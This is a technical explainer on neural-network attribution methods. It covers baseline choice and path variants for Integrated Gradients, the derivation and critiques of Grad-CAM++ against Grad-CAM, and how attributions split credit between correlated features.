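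A black pixel can now get credit, because most training images have some other colour in that place. But the total converges more slowly. After the same number of gradient computations (500 in the examples of Sturmfels and colleagues), it is further from its correct value than with a single baseline, because the choice of baseline adds sampling error.

Averaging over baselines can still give zero credit to a feature the model uses. In a linear model where feature $i$ has coefficient $w_i$, expected gradients gives the feature $w_i$ times its value minus the mean, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, the same as a mean baseline. The applicant with an average income still gets zero for income, because comparisons with richer and poorer applicants cancel out. On images, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. *FRInGe*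 (2026) lists alternatives that choose the set of baselines more deliberately, for instance to approximate the combinations of features that Shapley values use.

Tests have not identified a best baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified images, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred version. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a deletion test favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it does. In a second test, they replaced a box around the centre of the attributions, because much of a pixel's value can be predicted from its neighbours. All the baselines then scored about the same, only slightly better than random maps.

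The choice of baseline can still greatly affect a map's score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A map scores higher if the output rises quickly when the map's top pixels are added and falls quickly when they are removed. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with zeros as the baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

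Choosing the baseline whose map looks best is unsafe, because a convincing map may not show what the network relies on. Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner identified the digit. The network learned to rely on the corner and was over 99% accurate. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, traced the digit and looked more convincing.

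### When the path leaves the data

The straight-line path from a black baseline to a photograph consists of dimmed copies of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the network's output along such a path and found that it rose steeply near the black end and then levelled off. Most of the credit therefore came from very dark images, and a network that saw few of them in training may respond to them arbitrarily.

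In tabular data, correlation can make the intermediate inputs impossible. If the ice-cream models are given 20 °C and 68 °F, the halfway point from a baseline of zeros is 10 °C and 34 °F, which is impossible because 10 °C is 50 °F. With a baseline of 0 °C and 32 °F, every point on the path is a possible pair of readings, because the two scales have a straight-line relationship.

Resetting only one reading is worse. With a baseline of 0 °C and 68 °F, Fahrenheit's attribution is automatically zero, and every point on the path except the input is an impossible pair of readings. Celsius's attribution is then 360, 0, 180 or 720, depending on which of the four models the network learned, although all four make the same prediction at every real temperature. With a baseline of 0 °C and 32 °F, the two attributions add up to 360 in every model. The split still varies because the models' gradients differ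 even along a path that stays on the data.

The straight line between two real examples can pass through impossible inputs if the relationship between features is curved. Suppose a model receives the radius and area of a circular cell nucleus. A nucleus of radius 1 has an area of 3.1, and one of radius 3 has an area of 28.3. Halfway along the line, the radius is 2 and the area is 15.7, but a circle of radius 2 has an area of 12.6. Expected gradients has this problem too, since it draws straight lines between real examples.

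### Guided Integrated Gradients

If $\gamma(a)$ is the input at stage $a$ of any smooth path, straight or not, feature $i$ gets

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(a)\big)\,\gamma'_i(a)\,da$$

where $\gamma'_i(a)$ is the speed at which the feature is changing.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* chooses the path to reduce noise. It argues that irrelevant pixels often have large gradients along the straight line, and that these gradients point in similar directions from step to step, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. At each step, the method takes the pixels that have not reached their final values, moves only those with the smallest absolute gradients, usually the lowest 10%, and recomputes the gradients. It moves pixels with large gradients later, ideally after those gradients have fallen.

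For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), now with baseline (0, 1), the slope at the baseline is 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$, so the guided path moves $x_2$ first. $x_2$ goes from 1 to 3 without changing the output. Then $x_1$ moves from 0 to 2 at a slope of 3 and gets all 6 units of credit. The straight line would have given 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. Both totals are correct, but the guided path gives $x_2$ no credit for its part in the product.

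The method satisfies completeness, but it does not satisfy linearity in general, because the path depends on the model. The average of two models may follow a different path from either of them. The method is also slow, because each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for a single image cannot run in parallel.

The path may also stray far from the straight line. To limit this, the user can add anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the line that the path must pass through. The table below gives results from *Guided Integrated Gradients* with a black baseline. The score is the probability that a pixel inside the region marked by human annotators ranks above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

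| Method | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The gains on photographs are modest, and on retina scans the version without anchors did worse than the edge detector. A better baseline provides some of the same benefit. Averaging over two random baselines instead of using a black one reduced the advantage of the guided path without anchors from 0.057 to 0.033 on ImageNet and from 0.073 to 0.007 on Open Images.

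On Open Images, the edge detector agreed with human annotators better than Integrated Gradients did, which suggests that such agreement is weak evidence about what the network uses. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) later ran deletion tests on six image networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, and the guided path did worse than the straight one on all six. The guided path may produce tidier maps without ranking the pixels better.

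### Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replaced fading with sharpening. Their path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually removes the blur. If $L(\alpha)$ is the image at blur level $\alpha$, a pixel gets

$$\int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial L}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

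where $L$ stands for the value of that pixel. The reason for using blur is that it destroys structure without creating any. Fading in from random noise can create bright and dark spots that are not in the photograph, and the network may respond to those. In one of their examples, a noise baseline put credit outside the starfish that the network had recognised.

The path also shows how coarse the useful features are. For a steel arch bridge, most of the credit accumulated while the image was still quite blurred, but for a Maltese dog it accumulated when the image was nearly sharp, probably because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail.

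The most blurred image still serves as a baseline, although Xu and colleagues present the method as removing the need for one. The user has to choose a maximum blur strong enough to erase the information. The method also favours edges, because blurring changes pixels near them more than pixels in smooth areas. For a photograph of a baboon, the blur path emphasised the outline of the head and limbs, while the straight path from a greyscale copy emphasised the pink face.

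Using the blur path instead of a straight line from black raised agreement with human annotations from 0.710 to 0.738 on 9,684 ImageNet photographs. On 141 retina scans, agreement rose only from 0.828 to 0.831, and a second measure of agreement, the F1 score, fell from 0.307 to 0.293, so the retina result does not favour either path.

### Entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients

The method of Myana and colleagues keeps the straight line and changes how each step's credit is divided. It measures how much the output changes over a step and shares that change among the features with the weights

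$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the credit on the steepest features, and a high one spreads it evenly. Myana and colleagues recommend a value of 3. The weights add up to 1 at every step, so completeness still holds.

The new method loses other properties of Integrated Gradients. Consider the model $2x_1 - x_2$ with a third feature that it ignores, at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The output rises by 1, and Integrated Gradients gives 2, −1 and 0. With a temperature of 3, the new method gives 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16. No weight can be zero, so the ignored feature gets credit, which violates the dummy axiom. The second feature gets positive credit although it lowered the output, because squaring removes the sign of its slope. Attributions can still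 be negative, but only when the output falls along part of the path. The new method also drops the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so black pixels can get credit with a black baseline, but so can any other feature that equals its baseline value.

Myana and colleagues also tried putting the sign of the slope back into the weights. The maps then overlapped better with the objects but did worse on deletion on all six networks. The signed weights no longer add up to 1, so this variant loses completeness too.

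The unsigned method beat Integrated Gradients on deletion for all six networks. Its overlap with the outlined object, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.11 and 0.16, compared with between 0.02 and 0.08 for Integrated Gradients. But an earlier method that weights features directly by their squared slopes did about as well on deletion, so the softmax contributed little to that gain.

The largest reported gain is in stability. Under small random changes to the image, the maps changed about 1,600 to 16,000 times less than those of Integrated Gradients, or 4 to 84 times less relative to the size of the attributions. Some of this stability comes from spreading credit more evenly across pixels. A map that gave every pixel the same share would be very stable but useless to the user. The noise score that Myana and colleagues introduced kept improving as they raised the temperature, even after object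 overlap and deletion results had started to decline.

The method adds little computing time. On the same hardware, each step took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 for Integrated Gradients, 9.4 for the blur path and 31.7 for the guided path. Plain Integrated Gradients remains the safer choice for someone who needs to know whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or whether the model used it at all.

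### Choosing and reporting a baseline

A workable rule is to write down the comparison first and then find the baseline that expresses it.

1. State the question as a contrast, such as "Why did this applicant score 0.8 when the average applicant scores 0.3?"
2. Choose a baseline that matches the contrast. If there is no natural reference case, use expected gradients with training examples from a relevant group.
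3. Check that the baseline is a possible input, with correlated features reset together, and look at the output for it and for a few points along the path.
4. List the features that equal their baseline values. Their zeros say nothing about whether the model uses them.
5. Repeat the calculation with a second reasonable baseline.

A report of the attributions should give the baseline in original units, the model's output at that baseline, the path, the number of steps or samples, and the difference between the attributions' total and its correct value. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) gives a good example of using a second baseline to explain a model that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. One baseline was a flat signal of zeros, and the other was random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. Comparing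 a recording with zeros shows what the whole signal adds, while comparing it with noise shows what its patterns over time add.

Two baselines can give different attributions even when both results are correct and the model is stable. Even in a linear model, changing the baseline value of feature $i$ from $x'_i$ to $x''_i$ changes its attribution by $w_i(x'_i - x''_i)$. A statement such as "income mattered more than debt" is therefore incomplete without the baseline. Disagreement is more worrying when the baselines are meant to express the same thing, such as two draws of random noise, because the result then depends on an arbitrary detail.

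Agreement between baselines is reassuring only if the baselines differ in a way that matters. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with their method and found that black, white and other uniform colours gave similar deletion results, but these colours may agree because they share the same off-distribution path. Gaussian noise cut the attributions' overlap with objects by three quarters on one network and barely changed it on another, so a test on one network doesn't reliably predict results on another.

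## Computing Grad-CAM++ and what its weights assume

Grad-CAM++ takes little compute because it uses one forward and one backward pass at the actual input, with no baseline or path. Like the plain gradient, it fails under saturation, because its weights become zero.

The method refines Grad-CAM, which in turn generalises an older method called class activation mapping, or CAM. All of them work on the grid of a late convolutional layer and give cell $(i,j)$ the value

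$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ in that cell and $w_k$ is the channel's weight for the class (CAM leaves out the ReLU). They differ in how they compute $w_k$.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, proposed CAM for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer feeds global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, and a single linear layer turns the means into class scores. With $N$ cells per map and no bias term, the raw score of a class is

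$$z = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The inner sum on the right is the CAM value of one cell, and its weights are those of the linear layer. The cell values average to the raw score, so a CAM map accounts for the whole score, much like the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ do not have this property in general.

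VGG and AlexNet, two popular networks of the time, did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues removed their final layers, added the pooling, and retrained them on 1.3 million images. Classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. The change let a modified GoogLeNet trained only on image labels locate objects with an error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on outlined objects.

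Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining by using the average gradient as the weight:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM works with any differentiable layers after the feature maps, so it can explain an existing network without changing or retraining it. In a network of the CAM type, every derivative in map $k$ equals the linear layer's weight for that map divided by $N$. Grad-CAM therefore gives the CAM weights up to a common factor, which disappears when software scales the map for display. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods located objects about equally accurately. Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had an error of 56.5% for the top prediction, against 57.2% for CAM on the retrained version, while CAM did slightly better over the top five predictions (45.1% against 46.4%).

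### Why Grad-CAM++ changes the average

Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so it gives less weight to channels that respond to small patterns. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 80 cells and three channels, which respond to patterns covering 15, 4 and 2 cells. Each pattern indicates the class. Activations and gradients are both 1 in the covered cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern appears less than a seventh as bright as the largest, although one cell of either has the same effect on the score. In a photograph, the patterns might be several dogs at different distances, or the head and tail of one dog.

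The remedy is to replace the plain average with a weighted sum over cells that have positive gradients:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is an increasing function of the raw score $z$. In the example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set each $\alpha$ to one over the number of active cells. All three channels then get a weight of 1, and the three patterns appear equally bright.

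### Deriving the coefficients

A real network has no such tidy cells to count, so the method needs a general formula for $\alpha$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues start by assuming that the class score equals the weighted sum of the map totals:

$$Y = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

They insert the expression for $w_k$, drop the ReLU, and differentiate twice with respect to one activation while treating the coefficients as constants. Solving for the coefficient gives

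$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + S_k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}, \qquad S_k = \sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}$$

Second and third derivatives of a deep network are expensive. Two assumptions make them easy. One is that the output is exponential, $Y = e^z$. The other is that the rest of the network uses ReLUs, so that $z$ is piecewise linear in the activations and its own second derivative is zero away from the creases. Writing $g$ for the gradient $\partial z/\partial A^k_{ij}$, the first three derivatives of $Y$ are then $e^z g$, $e^z g^2$ and $e^z g^3$. The factor $e^z$ cancels, and for $g \neq 0$

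$$\alpha = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + S g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + gS}$$

Despite the method's reputation for using higher-order derivatives, an ordinary gradient and a sum of activations are all it needs.

If the gradient is positive and the map has no negative activations, $gS$ is at least zero, so the coefficient never exceeds 1/2. It is 0.48 when $gS = 0.1$ and 0.25 when $gS = 2$. The exponential is essential to the derivation because, if $Y$ is the raw score, its second and third derivatives are zero in a ReLU network and the formula becomes 0/0.

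The formula gives the three patterns similar weights only under some conditions. A map with $n$ active cells, each with activation 1 and gradient $g$, gets a weight proportional to $ng/(2 + ng)$. When $ng$ is large, this fraction is close to 1 regardless of $n$. When $ng$ is small, it is close to $ng/2$, which is proportional to the number of active cells, as in Grad-CAM.

| Rule | 15 cells | 4 cells | 2 cells |
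|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 7.5 | 2 | 1 |
| One over the number of active cells | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $1/(2 + gS)$ with $g = 1$ | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| $1/(2 + gS)$ with $g = 0.01$ | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

The table gives each weight relative to the smallest pattern's weight. When the gradient is 0.01, the correction Grad-CAM++ was designed to make almost disappears.

### The procedure, and what software does instead

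1. Run the network on the image. Keep the feature maps of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and the raw score $z$ of the class to explain.
2. Backpropagate from $z$ to that layer to get the gradient $g$ in every cell of every map.
3. Add up the activations in each map to get $S$.
4. In each cell with a positive gradient, compute $g/(2 + gS)$. The total over a map is its weight.
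5. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and apply the ReLU.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, and scale it to run from 0 to 1.

Step 4 omits the factor $e^z$, which is the same for every cell and cancels when step 6 scales the map. The scaling also removes information about how strong the evidence was. A class with a probability of 1% can have a map as bright as one with 99%, so brightness can't be compared across classes or images.

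Software that offers Grad-CAM++ may not follow these steps exactly. In version 1.2.0 of MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the denominator is $2g^2$ plus the sum of $A_{ab}\,g_{ab}^3$ over the map, so each activation is multiplied by the cube of its own cell's gradient. The published formula instead uses the gradient of the cell whose coefficient is being computed for every activation. The two agree if the gradient is the same wherever the map is active, but otherwise they can differ widely. For a map with two cells, both with activation 1, and gradients of 0.1 and −0.27, the published coefficient for the cell with the positive gradient is 0.45. The library's is about 7.6, well above the bound of 1/2, because the cell with the negative gradient almost cancels the denominator.

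MONAI also inverts the finished map by default, giving the most important region the value 0 and the least important the value 1. Plotted with an ordinary colour scale, the most important regions will look the least important.

### The original experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues mostly tested their maps by masking. They multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkened regions with low values, and ran the network on the masked image. If the score for the class falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. A rise counts as a drop of zero. They calculated the average drop over all images, where lower is better, and also counted the images on which masking raised the score.

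| Test | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16: average drop | 36.84% | 46.56% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16: score rose | 17.05% | 13.42% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007: average drop | 19.53% | 28.54% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007: score rose | 18.96% | 21.43% |
| 3,000 sports videos: average drop | 59.79% | 95.26% |

On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that often contain several kinds of object, masking with Grad-CAM++ lowered the score less on average, but masking with Grad-CAM raised it on more images. On the videos, the network lost almost all of its score when given only the parts that Grad-CAM kept, and more than half when given only those that Grad-CAM++ kept.

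A separate test of localization compared the maps with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. When only the parts of each map above a quarter of its maximum were kept, the overlap with the boxes was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. With the threshold at half the maximum, the overlap was 0.28 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.16 for Grad-CAM.

In the Grad-CAM++ paper, 13 people also compared pairs of maps for 250 images and said which one inspired more trust in the model. They preferred Grad-CAM++ in 44% of answers and Grad-CAM in 22%, and rated the two the same in the rest. This shows a preference for Grad-CAM++, but the participants could only judge which map looked convincing, as did the edge detector's outlines of handwritten digits.

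A more serious flaw in the masking results is that average drop rewards maps for keeping more of the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a map of all ones leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) compared the real methods with Fake-CAM, a deliberately meaningless map. In one set of results, Grad-CAM had an average drop of 66.42%, Grad-CAM++ 32.88%, and Fake-CAM 0.15%. Fake-CAM also raised the score on more images than either. So the 2017 numbers show that the network could still recognise more of the images through Grad-CAM++ masks, but not whether those masks picked out the evidence better or simply kept more of each image.

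### Nearly the same as using positive gradients

Lerma and Lucas (2022) found several errors in the derivation, which they describe in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*. The starting equation cannot determine the coefficients, because there is only one equation per class but one unknown for every cell of every map, or 100,352 unknowns for VGG-16. The derivation gets a unique answer only by treating the coefficients as constants, even though they depend on the activations. Similarly, differentiating both sides of $\alpha x = x^2$ with $\alpha$ held constant would give $\alpha = 2x$, when the correct answer is $\alpha = x$.

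Even with constant coefficients, differentiating the equation correctly produces terms that the published version lacks. These terms involve the other channels and how one activation changes the gradient at another. The published coefficients therefore may not satisfy the equation they were derived from. In the simplest case, a single cell with activation 1 and gradient 1, the coefficient is 1/3, and the right-hand side of the original equation is a third of the left.

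The choice of $e^z$ is also arbitrary. Any smooth, increasing function of the raw score is supposed to work, but $e^{\lambda z}$ gives the coefficient $1/(2 + \lambda gS)$. For the three patterns, a tiny $\lambda$ makes the weights proportional to size, and a huge one makes them equal. So $\lambda$ sets how much the method corrects for size, and the derivation gives no reason to choose $\lambda = 1$.

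To see how the formula behaves in practice, Lerma and Lucas computed its coefficients for VGG-16. On a sample image, the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, excluding outliers and cells with zero gradient. On 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, they again clustered around 1/2. A constant factor of 1/2 has no effect on a scaled map, so Grad-CAM++ is then almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero, a variant they call Grad-CAM⁺.

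To measure how close the two methods are, they masked 4,219 images that the network classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. For each image, they divided the network's output under one method's mask by its output under the other's, then took the geometric mean of these ratios.

| Comparison | Gradients of the raw score | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
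| Grad-CAM⁺ over Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM⁺ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

With gradients of the probability, dropping the negative gradients accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With gradients of the raw score, which the procedure calls for, it accounts for about 70% on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM⁺ also varies more across images with the raw score, from about 0.7 to 1.6 within one standard deviation, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for probabilities. A likely reason is that the probability of a confident prediction barely changes with the activations, so its gradients are tiny and the coefficients stay closer to 1/2. "Equivalent" is therefore too strong for the raw score, and the evidence comes from one network. The 2017 experiments do, however, support the importance of dropping negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas note that Grad-CAM++ did much worse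 in those experiments without the restriction to positive gradients.

Networks that end in global average pooling, such as ResNets and DenseNets, are another reason to expect near-equivalence. If the chosen layer feeds the pooling directly, all the gradients in a map are equal, so its coefficients are equal too. For a channel with mean activation $\bar A$ and a positive weight $w$ in the linear layer, the Grad-CAM++ weight is $w/(2 + w\bar A)$. Channels with negative weights get zero. The product $w\bar A$ is the channel's contribution to the raw score. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in this layer, so with a score of 20 the average contribution is about 0.01. Only channels that contribute far more than average have noticeably smaller coefficients. Apart from that, the method amounts to CAM without the negative weights.

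Lerma and Lucas also warn that the coefficients are numerically unstable because the denominator can come close to zero. They recorded coefficients from about −1.4 million to 560,000. This instability is mostly harmless. VGG's maps have no negative activations, so $gS$ can approach −2 only where the gradient is negative, and the ReLU in the weight formula multiplies those cells by zero. The instability is a real problem for layers whose activations can be negative, and for code that alters the denominator, as MONAI's does.

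Some Grad-CAM implementations already discard negative gradients, as Grad-CAM++ does, so a comparison of the two methods may be between two nearly identical calculations. Reading the code first can show whether this is the case.

### How it compares in 2026

In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods. They report that Grad-CAM++ covers multiple objects and object parts better, but still depends on gradients and on the coarse final layer. Several later methods change the source of the weights. Integrated Grad-CAM, for example, averages Grad-CAM-style scores along a path, so like Integrated Gradients it requires choosing a path and computing extra gradients.

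Recent tests do not support a general preference for Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) included both as baselines for its own new method, with 500 images per dataset. DINOv2 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers. The test treated each position in the list as a channel. The deletion score is the area under the class-probability curve as the top-ranked pixels are removed. Lower is better in every column.

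| Network and images | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 52.8% | 38.9% | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 54.1% | 41.2% | 0.093 | 0.122 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 13.2% | 13.4% | 0.533 | 0.520 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 30.7% | 41.8% | 0.585 | 0.541 |
| ResNet-50, flowers | 33.0% | 46.4% | 0.259 | 0.248 |
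| ViT-B/16, flowers | 31.2% | 29.2% | 0.468 | 0.487 |

On average drop, Grad-CAM++ scores clearly better in the first two rows and clearly worse with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and ResNet-50 on flowers. ResNet-50 is in both groups, so the architecture alone does not determine which method scores better. In five of the six rows, one method scores better on average drop and the other on deletion, although several of the gaps are within sampling error. The derivation also assumes a ReLU network, so it does not cover the transformer rows, where activations can be negative.

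Two applied studies from 2026 compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images each, and both chose Grad-CAM. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases from leaf photographs, the average drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. When pixels were added back in order of importance, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.932 and 0.925, and a random order scored 0.902. The proposed explanation is that this small network uses evidence from the whole leaf rather than from a few spots.

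The gap was much wider in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026). Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 97.4%, against 53.7% for Grad-CAM, because its maps kept tightly to the fingers while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Grad-CAM is usually criticised for the opposite, covering too little of an object. The result fits the suspicion that average drop favours broader maps. But Grad-CAM also did better on deletion (0.081 against 0.110) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774). Those tests depend more on how the map ranks pixels than on how much of the image it covers, so breadth probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

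Other applied work still chooses Grad-CAM++ for theoretical reasons. *MalariAI* (2026), which classifies malaria parasites in blood smears, argues that Grad-CAM gives too much credit to the location with the highest gradient when several locations contribute together. The formulas do not support this, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the map before using them, so a location with a high gradient gets the same channel weight as every other location.

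### What the weights assume

Grad-CAM++ has the same limitation. Its coefficients vary from cell to cell, but it still sums over the cells to get one weight per channel, then multiplies the channel's activation in every cell by that weight. This assumes that a pattern matters equally wherever it occurs. Suppose a two-cell map has an activation of 1 in the top cell and 3 in the bottom cell, but the rest of the network uses only the top cell, with gradients of 1 and 0. Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 1/2, so the cells get 0.5 and 1.5. Grad-CAM++ gives it a weight of 1/6, so they get 0.17 and 0.5. Both methods make the cell that the network ignores three times as bright as the one it uses.

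Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built and trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most CAM methods still gave that part positive scores. They also proved that Grad-CAM can do this on a simple masked network before any training. A bright region therefore does not prove that the network used that part of the image. LayerCAM, which Eshghi and colleagues include in their review, uses the positive gradient at each location instead of a shared weight, so the ignored cell in the small example would get zero.

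Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients, which assumes that evidence against a class does not belong in the explanation. Suppose a channel has a gradient of 0.3 in 10 cells and −0.3 in the other 70. Strengthening the channel everywhere would lower the class score, and Grad-CAM gives it a weight of −0.225. Grad-CAM++ uses only the 10 cells with positive gradients, so it gives the channel a positive weight. In a picture of a cat and a dog, a channel that responds to dogs can have a negative weight in the Grad-CAM map for "cat", which lowers the map's values over the dog. Grad-CAM++ can at most leave that channel out. This also matters when channels cancel each other.

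When the activations are non-negative, the Grad-CAM++ weights are also non-negative, so the weighted sum of the activations is never negative. The final ReLU, which is meant to remove regions belonging to other classes, therefore has no effect.

The last step, enlarging the grid, assumes that each cell stands for the patch of image beneath it. But the pattern that activates a cell can lie anywhere within the cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its activation. In VGG-16, with images 224 pixels wide, a cell of the last convolutional layer covers 16 by 16 pixels once enlarged, while its receptive field is 196 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the strongest influence, which is why the maps look sensible, but the network's structure does not guarantee this.

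The grid also limits the heatmap's detail. Zhou and colleagues attributed the original GoogLeNet's poor localization to its 7 by 7 grid, and removed layers to get a 14 by 14 grid. Small inputs make the problem worse. A standard ResNet shrinks its input by a factor of 32, so it turns a crop of 64 by 64 pixels into a 2 by 2 grid. Interpolating those four numbers still produces a smooth heatmap, but any outline finer than a quarter of the crop comes from the interpolation rather than from the network.

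## How Integrated Gradients divides credit between correlated features

The four ice-cream models turned the same temperature into the same prediction, and their attributions still differed. Exact copies show why with less arithmetic. Suppose a model receives one measurement twice, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every example, and computes

$$F(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

If both copies have the value $v$, the output is $v$ whatever the weights. The slope for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, and with a baseline of zeros Integrated Gradients gives the feature $w_i x_i$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, three of the models compare as follows:

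| Weights | Prediction | Attributions | Total | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, −5) | 2 | 12 and −10 | 2 | 11 | 61 |

The last row suggests that the second copy strongly lowered the output, and the middle row suggests that it had no effect. Each reading is correct for the model in that row. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature the function ignores always gets zero. In the middle row, the ignored feature carries exactly as much information as the one that gets all the credit.

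The pair's total is the same in every row, and this holds for nonlinear models too. Let the baseline give both copies the same value $c$, so that the whole path stays where $x_1 = x_2$. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 + \mathrm{IG}_2 = (v - c)\int_0^1\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}\right)da$$

The sum of the two slopes is the rate at which the output changes when both copies change together. Any two models that agree whenever the copies are equal have the same sum, so Integrated Gradients gives the two copies the same total credit in each. The split depends on the difference between the slopes, which describes what happens when one copy changes without the other, and no training example shows this. If the baseline resets only one copy, the total can also differ between the models, as in the ice-cream example.

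Real features are seldom exact copies, so the data affect how a fitted model splits weight between them. Take two standardized features with correlation $\rho$, and a linear model that fits the target by least squares. Moving a weight of $\delta$ from one feature to the other changes each prediction by $\delta(x_1 - x_2)$ and raises the mean squared error by $2\delta^2(1 - \rho)$. Going from an equal split to a single feature ($\delta = 0.5$) raises the error by 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5, but only by 0.01 at 0.98, which is about 1% of the variance of a standardized target. Going from an equal split to (6, −5) at a correlation of 0.98 raises it by 1.21, more than the entire variance. When features are strongly correlated, moderate splits therefore fit almost equally well, but extreme splits fit well only if the features are nearly exact copies.

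### How training settles the split

A penalty on squared weights favours an equal split, which has the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on absolute weights, used in the lasso, rules out (6, −5) but is the same for every split without a negative weight. With exact copies, the split then depends on the fitting algorithm. One that starts from zero and adjusts the weights in turn will put all the weight on the feature it adjusts first.

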